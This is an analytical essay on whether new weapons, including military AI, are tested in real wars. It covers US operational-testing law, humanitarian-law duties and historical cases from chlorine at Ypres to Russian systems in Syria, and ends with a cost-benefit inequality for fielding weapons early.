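# Testing New Weapons in War, and Whether the Practice Can Be Ended for Military AI

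## What counts as testing a weapon on a battlefield?

A battlefield trial is the use of a weapon in real fighting partly to learn how it performs. Armed forces have run such trials for more than a century, including with poison gas in 1915 and, more recently, with AI-guided drones in Ukraine and new missiles in Iran. Governments fighting for survival defend the practice because a weapon protects nobody during the years it spends on test ranges. Critics object that failures harm soldiers and civilians who never agreed to take part. Weighing these arguments requires knowing which uses of a weapon count as trials, and official labels are an unreliable way to tell.

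In the summer of 2025, Brave1, a state-backed Ukrainian defence-technology cluster, opened a scheme called Test in Ukraine to foreign companies. Digital State UA's *Ukraine Becomes Real-Time Lab for Global Military Innovation* advertised it as a chance to evaluate equipment "under real-world combat conditions". The first system to go through the scheme was an unmanned ground vehicle, a small robot for work near the front, made by the German firm Diehl, which also makes the IRIS-T air defence system. The robot went to the training ground of the Third Assault Brigade, where soldiers who knew such vehicles told Diehl's team what to change. Ukrainska Pravda's *IRIS-T manufacturer tests ground robot in Ukraine* (2025) quoted the digital ministry's more careful wording, "as close to combat as possible". In a statement published in UNITED24 Media's *German defense giant Diehl becomes first foreign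 firm to test military robotics*, the minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said both that companies could test "in combat conditions" and that they were already testing "at our training grounds".

Diehl's test was not a battlefield trial by the definition above. It was much closer to operational testing, in which ordinary troops try a weapon in realistic conditions before an army fields it widely.

### Four situations that look alike

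A small attack drone whose software recognises tanks could reach the battlefield in several ways. Its makers might hand it over untested to a unit that flies it at the enemy within days. They might first fly it two hundred times over a range, against parked hulks in good weather, and learn its hit rate there but nothing about how it copes with jamming. It might pass every test the army has before a crew uses it against a real tank. Or its owners might send a dozen to someone else's war, too few to make a difference there, along with engineers to bring home the recordings. The drone's first use in real fighting is its combat debut, whether or not anyone tested it beforehand.

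People use "testing in war" loosely for three different things. The first is how much a weapon was tested beforehand, which indicates what its users knew about it. The second is when it was first used in combat. The third is whether it was used in order to learn something, as when drones are shipped abroad to collect recordings. Only this purpose makes the use a battlefield trial. An untested drone's first use in combat is therefore a trial only if somebody meant to learn from it.

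Every army looks at how a new weapon performed, so "partly" in the definition has to mean more than that, or every first use would count as a trial. A workable criterion is whether the wish to learn changed anything, such as whether a commander chose the new missile over a proven one or the maker's engineers came along. A commander who fires the only missile available and reads the report afterwards has not run a trial. Outsiders will often be unable to tell the difference, because there is usually little evidence of motive.

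A desperate unit that launches an untested drone at an advancing column without intending to collect data is therefore not running a battlefield trial, even though it may put civilians at more risk than a careful trial of a familiar weapon would. A ban that covered only trials would not apply to that unit.

### The usual path, and where a war cuts in

The United States publishes its testing rules in unusual detail, so its process is the easiest to follow. Defense Acquisition University's *Operational Testing* lists the stages for large programs in order. Engineers first run developmental tests, which check whether the design meets its specification. A factory then makes a small batch, and troops carry out operational tests. Officials next decide whether to begin full-rate production, and an approved weapon is then used and maintained for years.

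*Title 10* of the U.S. Code defines operational testing as a "field test, under realistic combat conditions", to find out whether a weapon is effective and suitable in the hands of "typical military users". A computer simulation alone does not qualify. The maker's employees may take part only in jobs they would also do when the system goes to war. The law defines low-rate production as the minimum quantity needed to supply these tests and prepare the factory to make more. An independent civilian official, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), must approve in writing the test plan for a major program. After the test, the Director tells the Secretary of Defense and Congress whether it was adequate and whether the weapon is fit for combat.

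The Pentagon's own instruction, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), divides the work into five kinds of event:

- an early operational assessment, which can rest on documents and early test data;
- an operational assessment, often of a pre-production model;
- the initial operational test, with articles that match what the factory will deliver;
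- follow-on tests, after modifications or when the threat changes;
- an operational demonstration, for programs on the fast track for prototypes.

AI-enabled systems are due "more dynamic" follow-on testing, on the ground that they go on changing after delivery.

The decision to field a weapon is separate from all of these events. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) distinguish three acts: testing produces data, evaluation judges the data against stated criteria, and an authority, usually outside the test organisation, then weighs that judgment against need, cost and schedule. During a war, that authority gives need a great deal of weight.

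A battlefield trial can interrupt this path at any point once a working prototype exists, and American law allows it. The U.S. Code bars a major weapon program from going beyond low-rate production before its initial operational test, but it does not bar use of the weapon. In 2006 Congress added a requirement that, if the Department of Defense decides on operational use first, the Director must report "as soon as practicable" after that decision. For urgent needs, which the department aims to meet in under two years, it asks for some evidence before deployment and schedules a further assessment afterward, with feedback from users in between. An operational assessment can also support early fielding in a single theatre of war, but it then covers the weapon only for that tailored use. Live-fire tests, which measure how well a vehicle and its crew survive a hit and how much damage a munition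 does, are an even weaker barrier, because the U.S. Code lets the President suspend those requirements "in time of war or mobilization".

Prototype warfare is a military doctrine of routinely sending unfinished systems to operations early and improving them from the results. Hoijtink (2022), in *‘Prototype warfare’*, traces it to Robert Leonhard, a US lieutenant colonel who argued in 1998 that technology would soon change too fast for mass production, so armies should field small numbers of prototypes suited to particular missions. Two decades later, a British general called deployed operations "the ultimate laboratories for innovation". Hoijtink objects that such a programme cannot fail by its own standards, because any result counts as data and a bad result calls for another experiment, while the people who live with the failures are somewhere else. The argument rests mostly on doctrine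 and speeches, and the case Hoijtink studies most closely is a Dutch army data centre from the COVID-19 pandemic that involved no weapon, so the paper is better evidence of how armed forces talk than of what happens at a front.

### Three duties in every attack

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, places three duties on those who plan and carry out attacks. Distinction requires them to aim only at fighters and military objects, not at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the expected concrete military advantage. The duty to take precautions in attack requires them to do what is feasible to check the target, choose weapons and tactics that spare civilians, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be wrong or the harm excessive.

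All three duties depend on knowing roughly what the weapon will do. Go back to the drone that recognises tanks, and suppose that range tests show it takes one tractor in fifty for a tank. In an empty border zone that figure may be tolerable. In farmland at harvest time it may rule the drone out, or oblige the commander to pick another weapon. A commander with no figure at all has nothing to put into the estimate, and the law has no lighter standard for an attack that doubles as an experiment. (States also have a separate duty to review new weapons before using them.)

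Negotiators have tried to write this dependence down for autonomous weapons. They meet in a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members decide by consensus. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) would prohibit the use of such weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires. It only recommends ("should") that states run tests before deployment, including realistic simulations. The December 2025 draft was provisional throughout, because no part would count as agreed until the whole text was.

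### Three kinds of military AI

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human action. An old example is the Israeli-made Harpy, which circles over an area until it picks up the signal of an enemy radar, then dives on the radar. A person chose radars as the kind of target, but under the GGE on LAWS draft, that choice does not stop a weapon from counting as autonomous.

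The word "autonomous" is easily misunderstood because it can describe how a vehicle drives or how a weapon's targets are chosen. The Ukrainian outlet Defense Express identified Diehl's robot as the Ziesel, without official confirmation. According to Defence Industry Europe's *Diehl Defence conducts successful Spike LR missile firings from Ziesel*, the vehicle has since fired a guided missile for the first time, and Diehl can fit it with a kit for "fully autonomous operation". A self-driving vehicle is not an autonomous weapon system if a soldier picks the target and fires, but it becomes one when software takes over that choice. That change might need no new hardware, so tests of the earlier version would reveal little about the later one.

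A decision-support system proposes targets or plans to people who make the final decision. The best-known is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of a 2017 Pentagon project to spot objects in drone video. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in *Written Statement for the Record* that Maven and a companion data platform had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks in Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran that began in February 2026.

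Agentic AI pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own tools and sources of information. In June 2026 the Pentagon, by then called the Department of War, launched one such system, Agent Network (*DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*). Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. The department insists that Agent Network does not select or strike targets on its own. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) noted that concerns about the power and governance of such agents persist.

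So Agent Network is decision support by role and agentic in how it works, and Richard and colleagues explain why being agentic matters. An agent that chooses which sources to query also determines what the commander sees, so part of the decision moves to the software without anyone having ordered it. Such a system may also carry memory from one watch to the next, so that the system in service no longer quite matches the one that was tested. The researchers conclude that some of the evidence can come only from service itself, and that the determination to field becomes "a continuing act". They base this on 240 published testing practices and a dozen interviews, and ran no experiments of their own. If they are right, monitoring an agentic system in use becomes very hard to distinguish from running a battlefield trial of it.

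### A habit, a norm or a rule?

Armies paint their vehicles in dull colours out of habit. If one army switched to orange, the others would be puzzled but would not protest. A norm is a shared expectation, written or unwritten, about what states should or should not do, and a state that breaks one can expect reproach. Breaking a legal rule also gives other states grounds for a legal complaint. Some legal rules come from treaties and others from custom. To identify a customary rule, the International Law Commission, a UN body of jurists, looks for "a general practice" that states have "accepted as law". The practice must be widespread and consistent, though it need not be old. States must also follow it from a sense of legal right or obligation, so usage alone does not create a legal rule.

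States plainly have no legal duty to test weapons on the battlefield. Calling the practice a customary right would also be a stretch, because states would have to claim such a right, and they have had little reason to. International law generally leaves states free to do what no rule forbids, and a state that uses a lawful weapon in a lawful attack does not have to explain what it hoped to learn. On this view, battlefield testing is a permissive custom in the everyday sense, something armies do and have never had to justify.

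Officials have begun to describe wartime testing as an advantage. Fedorov offered combat conditions to foreign firms as an attraction. Stanley listed the ability "to test and refine systems in live environments" among the assets that no private company can replicate. That phrase could cover exercises as well as wars, but in the same statement Stanley presented the Iran campaign as validating the department's approach "in real time" and said the question of whether that approach works was closed. Stanley gave figures for speed and volume (targets struck, planning time saved, users added) but no error rate, which a commander needs to judge distinction and proportionality. Hoijtink's worry about experiments being taken as proof of their own success looks stronger here than in the Dutch case.

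The same governments also expect weapons to pass tests before they are used. Congress made operational testing a condition of full production, and the Department of War promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" for Agent Network. While governments hold this expectation, their praise for what they learn by using weapons early does not yet amount to a settled norm in favour of battlefield trials. I would call such trials a habit that some officials have started to defend, and the evidence for even that comes from a handful of countries, chiefly the United States, Britain and Ukraine.

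Whether the practice is a habit or a norm matters to anyone who wants it to stop. Armies may drop a habit once a safer method does the same job. Officials who defend a norm will give reasons for it, and the hardest to answer is that a country under invasion has no time for the usual process.

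## Which weapons were first tried out in war?

Armies at war were claiming to have no time for proper tests long before AI. British generals acted on that claim with the tank in 1916, and their critics called the hurry a blunder. Other wartime trials had little to do with urgency. Six well-known cases, from chlorine in 1915 to Russian missiles in Syria a century later, roughly show the range. The same questions apply to each: what the users did not know about the weapon, who decided to use it anyway, who stood to get hurt, what anyone measured, what followed, and whether the case was a battlefield trial or only a combat debut.

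### Chlorine at Ypres, 1915

By the end of 1914 the armies in France and Belgium had dug in, and German chemists were looking for a way to drive soldiers out of trenches. They first tried a sneezing powder, which had no useful effect, and then tear gas shells, which did little on the Russian front in January 1915 because the liquid hardly evaporated in the cold. The chemist Fritz Haber then proposed releasing chlorine from steel cylinders and letting the wind carry it to the enemy lines. Chlorine is heavier than air, so it sinks into trenches.

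According to Friedrich and James (2017), in *From Berlin-Dahlem to the Fronts of World War I*, the German army abandoned a trial at the Wahn proving ground near Cologne because the gas was too dangerous, and the high command decided to test a gas cloud directly in battle. The first full trial was therefore on French troops.

The German army released poison gas at Ypres in 1915 in an operation "intended to test its combat effectiveness", according to the German official history. Former staff officers wrote that history from files that Allied bombing later destroyed, and Humphries and Maker (2007) published a translation of the relevant chapter in *The First Use of Poison Gas at Ypres, 1915*. Erich von Falkenhayn, the chief of the general staff, would not use gas in the coming offensive in Galicia because he did not want that attack to depend on an unreliable weapon. The army chose Ypres in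 order to test the gas, so the operation was a battlefield trial in the full sense. The historian Simon Jones recounts that two senior commanders raised moral and military objections, but the Germans believed that the Allies lacked the chemical industry to retaliate with gas.

Wind forced the Germans to call off seven attempts. On 22 April they postponed a dawn attack until six in the evening, then opened 5,730 cylinders along about six kilometres of front and released some 150 tons of chlorine. Near Pilkem the infantry met no resistance and reached its objective forty minutes later. At Steenstraate, where the release partly failed, German units took the village late in the day with heavy casualties. There was now a wide gap in the Allied line, but darkness was falling and the Germans had almost no reserves to send through it. Falkenhayn had refused the local army an extra division, partly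 because he doubted that the gas would work.

The soldiers in the gassed trenches were French and Algerian. Casualty counts differ widely. Friedrich and James give about 1,000 dead and 5,000 injured, while ChemistryViews gives more than 1,100 dead and 7,000 injured. The official history puts French losses that day at 18,000, which must include many losses from causes other than gas. The gas also endangered the Germans, whose soldiers had no complete gas mask until September. A small test cloud had injured Haber three weeks before the attack.

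The Germans learned more from later gas releases than from the first. The release on 2 May achieved almost nothing. The enemy had simple protection by then, the wind was gusting, and the crews could not open their cylinders together because shellfire had cut the telephone lines. In 1931 one of the corps commanders judged that gas had worked only once in the whole operation, on 22 April north of Pilkem. Much of that first success came from surprise, which no later attack could reproduce.

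Haber turned his institute over to gas warfare, and its staff grew to 1,500. Britain had a chemical weapons committee by May 1915 and a testing station at Porton Down by March 1916. France centralised its gas research in June 1915. States did not agree to ban the use of gas in war until ten years after Ypres.

### Tanks on the Somme, 1916

Lord Kitchener, the British war minister, asked for a field test of the tank in December 1915, before one was ready. Without a test, he wrote, "we may be wasting material and men uselessly". Melvin's *Ernest Swinton, the Sapper and the Advent of the Tank*, an admiring account of the engineer officer who campaigned for the machine, quotes the minute. Kitchener got his demonstration on 2 February 1916, when the prototype crossed a mock battlefield, including a trench nine feet wide, on a country estate at Hatfield. He called it a "pretty mechanical toy",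 but the army in France wanted tanks, and the order grew from 40 to 150. That summer the crews trained on a model battlefield in Suffolk more than a mile and a half wide.

The tank had been tested far more than chlorine before it was used in war. But nobody knew how many tanks would keep going across real shell craters, or how infantry and artillery should work with them. According to Oxford University Press, most of the officers directly under Sir Douglas Haig, the British commander in France, had not heard of tanks until the month before the attack.

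Haig made the decision. In April 1916 Swinton told him that 150 tanks would be ready by the end of July. Haig replied that this was too late and that he urgently needed 50 by 1 June. Swinton and Maurice Hankey, the secretary of the government's war committee, had warned against using a few tanks early and giving away the surprise. Haig's biographer Duff Cooper, in *Haig's War Diaries* (1935), thought that Swinton had never said so to Haig. Both accounts may be true, because the warning may have circulated in London without reaching Haig's headquarters in France.

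The factories delivered late, and the tanks first fought on 15 September. Of the 49 tanks the army made ready, 32 reached the start line, and 14 of those broke down or got stuck. The Tank Museum's *Tanks at Flers* quotes a gunner who recalled that practically none of the crews had ever been in action and that their briefing was "quite inadequate". British infantry also bore much of the risk. Cheshire Roll's *Battle of Flers Courcelette* describes how a corps commander at High Wood insisted on supporting his men with tanks instead of artillery, although tank officers had warned him that the vehicles could not cope with the tree stumps.

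Nobody had planned any measurements. Haig concluded that the army took its objectives wherever the tanks advanced and failed where they did not. That is a poor comparison, because tanks were more likely to advance where the ground was firm and the defence weak, and those conditions would also have helped infantry attacking without tanks. The War Office still agreed within a week to order a thousand more tanks.

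Cooper defended Haig by arguing that the battle might have proved decisive that autumn, and that nobody can accurately gauge a weapon's value before trying it in war. Most of the evidence about Haig's motives supports the first argument. He wanted tanks to help a stalled offensive, and there is little sign that he sent them to learn anything. Under the strict definition, this was a combat debut and not clearly a trial, although the army learned a great deal from it. Churchill complained afterwards that the generals had revealed an invaluable secret for the sake of "a few ruined villages". The damage was smaller than he feared, since the German army was slow to build its own tanks. At Cambrai, fourteen months later, the British attacked with 378 fighting tanks of a much better design.

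### German, Italian and Soviet arms in Spain, 1936–39

Germany used the Spanish Civil War, among other purposes, to try out its weapons. Hermann Göring testified at Nuremberg in March 1946 that he had urged Hitler to help Franco's rebellion both to stop the spread of communism and to test his young air force "in this or that technical respect" (International Military Tribunal, 1947). He sent experimental fighter units to Spain along with bombers and anti-aircraft guns, and kept rotating the crews so that many men would gain experience. The German contingent, the Condor Legion, had a squadron named "Experimental Flight" (Juntunen, 1990, *U.S. Army Attaches and the Spanish Civil War, 1936-1939*).

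Germany tested weapons in the Spanish Civil War on a modest scale. According to *A Little World War* (Rehman, 2026), between 17,000 and 19,000 Germans passed through its Condor Legion, but never more than 6,000 at once, and they flew 27 types of aircraft. They risked their lives, as did the 2,000 to 3,000 Soviet personnel on the Republican side. In one of the first Soviet tank attacks, at Seseña in October 1936, a Soviet captain commanded forty-five men, thirty of them Soviet soldiers. But most of those who died in the war were Spanish, including civilians killed when German and Italian aircraft bombed Guernica.

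The American attaché in Spain called the country a laboratory in 1937, and American Rifleman's *A Deadly Testing Ground* (2026) shows that the idea is still in circulation. The strongest evidence for it is how the fighting changed tactics and tank design. German fighter pilots switched from rigid formations of three to two loose pairs after fast Soviet monoplanes exposed the weakness of the old formation. The small Panzer I tank, which carried only machine guns, was no match for the Soviet T-26 with its 45 mm cannon, and this hastened the development of heavier German tanks. The T-26 was in turn vulnerable to German anti-tank guns, and historians trace some features of the later T-34 to that weakness.

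The historian Jeremy Black, in *What military lessons can we learn from Ukraine?*, doubts the larger claim that Spain was a dress rehearsal for the Second World War. The war at sea was small, air forces did little compared with what came later, and nobody fought anything like the German offensives of 1939 to 1941. Black quotes the tank theorist J. F. C. Fuller, who visited Franco's army in 1937, saw few tanks and no tank tactics, and concluded that there was nothing to learn from them. A British attaché warned the next year that anyone with "a little adroitness" could use the war to prove any theory they already held. Some contemporaries drew conclusions that look odd in hindsight, including a writer in The Spectator (1937) who found the defence stronger than ever, less than three years before German armour broke through in France.

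Black argues persuasively that the war in Spain was too small to test a theory of mass tank attacks, but a small war can still reveal that a tank's gun is too weak or that pilots are flying in the wrong formation. Spain could serve as a laboratory for lessons of that size. Evidence that people at the time called Spain a testing ground shows what they expected to learn, but does not establish what they learned. Juntunen openly lists the idea of Spain as a testing ground among the study's assumptions.

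How much each country learned also depended heavily on what happened to the reports at home. Soviet observers saw correctly that tanks scattered among the infantry achieved little. Stalin then had Marshal Tukhachevsky, the leading advocate of large tank formations, killed in his purges, and it became dangerous to defend Tukhachevsky's ideas. In 1939 the Red Army broke up its big mechanised units and spread its tanks among the infantry, as had failed in Spain. Italy sent more than 80,000 soldiers, but it kept whole divisions in Spain for long periods, so their experience did not spread, and it had no staff that routinely studied reports. In 1940 the Italian army still had the faults that its defeat at Guadalajara had exposed in March 1937. Germany did have a staff that studied reports, and it sent its veterans back to teach others.

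### The atomic bombs, 1945

Nobody had ever detonated a gun-type atomic bomb before an American crew dropped one on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. In this design, an explosive charge fired one piece of uranium down a barrel into another, and together they were enough for a nuclear explosion. The designers did not test a complete bomb because they had tested its parts and trusted the mechanism, and because a full test would have used up the only one they had enough enriched uranium to make. It exploded with a force of about 15,000 tons of TNT, according to *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005). The bomb dropped on Nagasaki three days later used explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium. This design needed such exact timing that scientists had already detonated a device of this kind in New Mexico on 16 July, in the Trinity test.

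So there was little doubt that the Hiroshima bomb would go off, but much more about what it would do to a city. A Target Committee of officers and scientists considered this in the spring. Its task, according to Nuclear Museum's *Target Committee Recommendations*, was to find the targets that would produce the most effective destruction and the greatest psychological effect. When the members met on 10 and 11 May, they looked for large urban areas that blast could damage and that the air force was unlikely to attack before August, and noted that the air force would reserve such cities for them. By late May, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, they favoured Kokura Arsenal, Hiroshima, Niigata and Kyoto, none of which the main American bomber force had yet bombed. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, refused to include Kyoto because of its history, and Nagasaki joined the list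 only at the end of July.

At the May meeting, according to the minutes, the members emphasized that the first use should be spectacular enough for the whole world to grasp what the weapon was. An undamaged city would show this better than ruins. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, gave a second reason in his memoirs, writing that the targets should not have suffered earlier air raids, so that his staff could assess the bomb's effects accurately. He also wanted the first city to be large enough to contain all the damage, which would help to establish the bomb's power. An aircraft that flew with the bomber dropped instruments by parachute to record the blast. Survey teams came after the surrender, and from 1947 an American commission examined survivors for years without treating them.

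Those who call the atomic bombings of Japan an experiment point to the cities spared from earlier bombing, the instruments dropped to measure the blasts, and the use of two bomb designs within three days. Most historians of the decision reply that American leaders were trying to end a war. Malloy's *'The Rules of Civilized Warfare'* complicates both positions. Early discussions in Washington concerned a military target. The assumption that the bomb would be used on cities apparently developed at Los Alamos in 1943 and 1944, largely because of technical worries about delivering the weapon and making it work. Those early choices continued to influence planning, along with the wish to use the bomb quickly for military and diplomatic ends.

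By the criterion used here, the wish to learn did change something, since it was one reason for sparing certain cities and then choosing among them. There is no good evidence that it decided whether to use the bomb. The use of two designs is weak evidence for that, since Trinity had already shown that the plutonium type worked and the order of 25 July told the air force to drop further bombs as soon as they were ready. Hiroshima was an act of war that also served as an experiment. This excuses nobody, because the people of the city had been spared ordinary bombing partly so that scientists could measure the effects of the atomic bomb. An early air force report, in the collection of the National Security Archive, gave 100,000 deaths in Hiroshima as a "conservative estimate". Later estimates of deaths by the end of 1945 run from about 70,000 to 140,000.

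### Sensors, guided bombs and herbicides in Vietnam

In 1961, during the Vietnam War, the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, opened a centre in Saigon with the South Vietnamese army to develop and test equipment for fighting guerrillas. Its staff soon began spraying herbicides from the air to test whether the chemicals would strip the forests where the guerrillas hid and kill the crops they ate. President Kennedy approved wider use that November, with the support of the South Vietnamese president, Ngo Dinh Diem. By 1971 American aircraft had sprayed more than 70 million litres.

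The testers measured what the commanders had asked about, mainly how far one could see through the trees after spraying, but not what the chemicals did to people. The best-known mixture, Agent Orange, contained a highly toxic dioxin, and the military stopped using it only in 1970, after a laboratory study had linked one of its ingredients to birth defects in mice. Analysts at RAND, a research institute that worked for the Pentagon, reported in 1967 that destroying crops hurt farmers far more than guerrillas, but the crop spraying continued.

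With sensors, the problem was instead how success was measured. From late 1967, aircraft dropped thousands of microphones and vibration detectors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the supply route through Laos. The devices radioed their signals to computers in Thailand, where operators located moving trucks and called in air strikes. A group of civilian scientists proposed the system, and Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, adopted it. The air force judged it by the number of trucks destroyed, which nobody could check because most strikes took place at night and under trees. It eventually claimed to have destroyed more trucks than intelligence analysts estimated North Vietnam had.

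The trial of laser-guided bombs produced much better evidence. Crews based in Thailand first used them in combat in 1968, after tests on ranges in the United States, and photographs showed how far each bomb had landed from its target. In May 1972 a few aircraft with guided bombs broke the Thanh Hoa bridge, which had survived hundreds of sorties with unguided bombs. Laser-guided bombs have been standard equipment in the American air force ever since. Of the three trials, all run by the same armed forces in the same war, only this one had an outcome that was both important and easy to observe.

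### Russian systems in Syria from 2015

Russia entered the Syrian war in September 2015 to save the government of Bashar al-Assad. Within a week, its navy had fired 26 Kalibr cruise missiles from the Caspian Sea at targets about 1,500 kilometres away, the missile's first use in combat. Russian aircraft were already bombing the same opponents from a base inside Syria, so the long-range strike was hardly necessary militarily. It was at least as much a demonstration to NATO and arms buyers as a test. President Putin said that December that it was hard to imagine a better exercise.

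Russia's defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, said that Russia had tried 162 types of new and modernised weapons in Syria by early 2017, and that ten had fallen short. By 2021 he put the total at more than 320. These totals are hard to interpret because Shoigu did not publish the criteria for passing, and a ministry that wants to export weapons has a strong incentive to call each deployment a successful test.

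One failure that did become public was that of the Uran-9, a small unmanned tank that soldiers steer and fire by radio. In 2018 researchers from a defence ministry institute told a conference that operators in Syria had lost contact with it seventeen times for about a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. Among buildings, they could control it only from a few hundred metres away, a small fraction of the intended range. Tests in open country would probably not have revealed these serious problems. The army still accepted the Uran-9 into service in 2019.

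Syrians bore most of the risk. Monitoring groups attribute thousands of civilian deaths to Russian air strikes, though nobody can say how many were caused by weapons being tested. The Russians also faced an opponent with almost no air defences, which limited what they could learn. Their columns advanced on Kyiv in 2022 without enough infantry or air cover, and Rehman compares the result to the Italian defeat at Guadalajara.

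### Intent, secrecy and who was harmed

The intent to test a weapon is clearest at Ypres, where the high command chose a minor operation for the trial, and least clear on the Somme. In Spain, Japan and Syria, governments had other reasons to fight but also used the fighting to learn about their weapons. These mixed motives are an obstacle to any rule against battlefield trials, because a government can nearly always point to a real military purpose.

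Secrecy usually made the trials worse. The British told so few people about the tank that the infantry had hardly any time to practise with it. An American attaché in Berlin found that officials there guarded the lessons of Spain as a state secret, which kept them from allies as well as rivals. Russia, by contrast, advertised its trials in Syria, much as Ukraine does now. Such publicity is no better as evidence, because it mainly covers successes.

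Only some of these weapons harmed people on the side that was learning from their use, and those people had a way to make themselves heard. Haig asked for thicker armour two days after his own tank crews had gone into action. French soldiers at Ypres and the residents of Hiroshima had no such way to reach the people studying the results. In Vietnam, Agent Orange harmed both Americans and Vietnamese. American veterans who blamed it for their illnesses sued its manufacturers and won a $180 million settlement in 1984. Vietnamese plaintiffs sued over the same chemicals twenty years later, and an American court dismissed their case.

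## Why do militaries test in war, and what do they learn?

Falkenhayn used chlorine at Ypres to find out whether it worked, while Haig used tanks on the Somme because his offensive had stalled. Governments since then have had other reasons for using unproven weapons. Some of these reasons would persuade a careful person, but others hold up only if the people deciding ignore someone else's losses.

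### Reasons for going early

The most obvious reason to test in war is that people may die while a weapon waits for peacetime tests to finish. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the American Patriot air-defence missile could not engage Iraq's stretched version of the Soviet Scud, which flew faster than the missiles Patriot was designed to stop. Davis (1992) told the House in *Operation Desert Storm*, testimony for Congress's audit office, that the Army and its contractors changed Patriot's software in less than a week. The Army owned three of the improved PAC-2 interceptors when Iraq invaded, and had about 600 in the Gulf region by the end of January 1991. A thorough test programme ending in 1993 would have been too late for people in Riyadh and Tel Aviv, who were under Scud attack that winter.

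Militaries also test in war because a test range has no enemy on it. *Prototype Warfare in the Maritime Domain* (Kaushal and Louth, 2026), a paper from the British defence institute RUSI, reports that engineers in Ukraine have to update equipment about every six weeks to keep up with Russian electronic warfare. It argues that peacetime tests check whether a system meets written requirements, while war upsets the assumptions behind those requirements. (Subsea Craft, a British maker of military boats, supported the research, and Louth sits on its board.) Testers can play the enemy, but they can only use the tricks they have thought of. Iraq may have made its Scud missiles harder to intercept without intending to. To gain range, its engineers lengthened the missile's fuel tanks and cut its warhead from about 1,000 kilograms to 300. The new missile tended to break up as it fell, and Patriot then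 had to find the warhead in a stream of debris.

Collecting data has become a separate reason to test in war. Software that recognises vehicles needs pictures of vehicles as they look in war, when they may be camouflaged, burning or half hidden by trees. An article in Wavell Room (2019), a British military journal, imagined a "data lake" that would collect feedback from deployed operations for machine learning. Kaushal and Louth call the soldier in such a scheme a "prosumer", who uses a product and also produces knowledge that its maker can sell. They think armed forces should compensate small firms mainly with operational data and access to soldiers, because private investors can supply the money. This arrangement gives a firm a reason to want its product used in a war even when the product does little for the army using it.

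War also loosens rules that restrict data collection at home. Canada's privacy commissioner found that the facial-recognition company Clearview AI had broken the country's privacy laws, but Ukrainian officials welcomed its software for identifying Russian soldiers and the dead. Militaries can want data so much that they collect it at home even without a war. In the case of the Dutch data centre that Hoijtink studied, the defence minister admitted that the army had used the pandemic to collect and model data on Dutch citizens because it had no combat to learn from at the time.

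Use in war also helps companies sell weapons. Foreign buyers cannot easily tell a good drone from a bad one, and sellers all make much the same claims. Use in a real war seems to offer evidence that the seller could not have staged. The Ploughshares Monitor's *Ukraine’s battle-tested tech* (2024), published by a Canadian disarmament group, notes that this matters especially for AI that began as a civilian product. Only 58 of an estimated 200 Ukrainian drone companies then had contracts with their own government, so many had good reason to seek buyers abroad.

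Sellers choose which engagements to advertise. The army that used the weapon might give a fuller account, but it wants to encourage its troops and impress donors. "Combat-proven" may therefore mean little more than that a weapon has been used in combat. A maker can also claim the label after a handful of uses, even if nobody counted the misses. Makers who want sales therefore have much more reason to get their weapons into a war than to measure how well they work there.

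Finally, governments fear that a rival will learn first. Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, told commanders in a memo that military AI would be a race in which "speed wins", according to Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) dates the memo and two others in its set to 9 January 2026. Hegseth also said that the department now treated barriers in test and evaluation as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

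This fear reinforces itself. If two rivals each field a weapon early because the other might, both give up safety and neither gains a lead. It is also unclear how long a lead in battlefield lessons lasts. If jamming changes every six weeks, many of the lessons go out of date about as fast, and the army keeps mostly the ability to learn quickly, which it can practise in exercises.

### The choice as an inequality

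Hegseth wrote in his memo to commanders that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well an AI system does what its users intend. He did not say how large either risk was.

Let G be the expected gain from having the weapon in use earlier, and V the value of what its use teaches. Let C be the expected cost to whoever decides, such as their own soldiers hurt, money wasted, or a secret given away to the enemy. A decider who looks only after their own side fields the weapon early when

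G + V > C

Now let H be the expected harm to everybody else, including civilians near the target and people under the flight path. Somebody who counted them too would field the weapon early only when

G + V > C + H

If G + V falls between C and C + H, the decider will use the weapon in war even though it is expected to do more harm than good. Suppose that G is 4, V is 3, C is 5 and H is 6. The total gain of 7 is more than the decider's own losses of 5, but less than the 11 that results from adding the harm to others. The decider would decide against the weapon only if they gave harm to others more than a third of the weight they gave their own losses.

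This can happen without malice. Commanders can sincerely weigh every harm they are told about and still misjudge the total, because people like the residents of Hiroshima have no way to tell them what they stand to lose.

Leaving things out can also make the decision more cautious. G should include strangers whom the weapon would protect, but a procurement official may have little reason to think about them. Kaushal and Louth report that British officials who run programmes risk personal liability if they go around the normal process. An official who answers for accidents but not for delays will tend to wait too long. The inequality therefore predicts too much caution in a peacetime procurement office and too little at a headquarters in a foreign country.

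V is the term people most often take for granted. Information has value only if it could change a later decision. Suppose an army must decide whether to buy a thousand drones, which have an even chance of working well. The purchase is worth 10 if they work and loses 6 if they don't, so buying without a trial is worth 2 on average. A trial that reliably shows whether the drones work would let the army buy them only if they do, which is worth 5 on average, so V is 3. A trial that would show success whether or not the drones work can't change the decision, so its V is zero.

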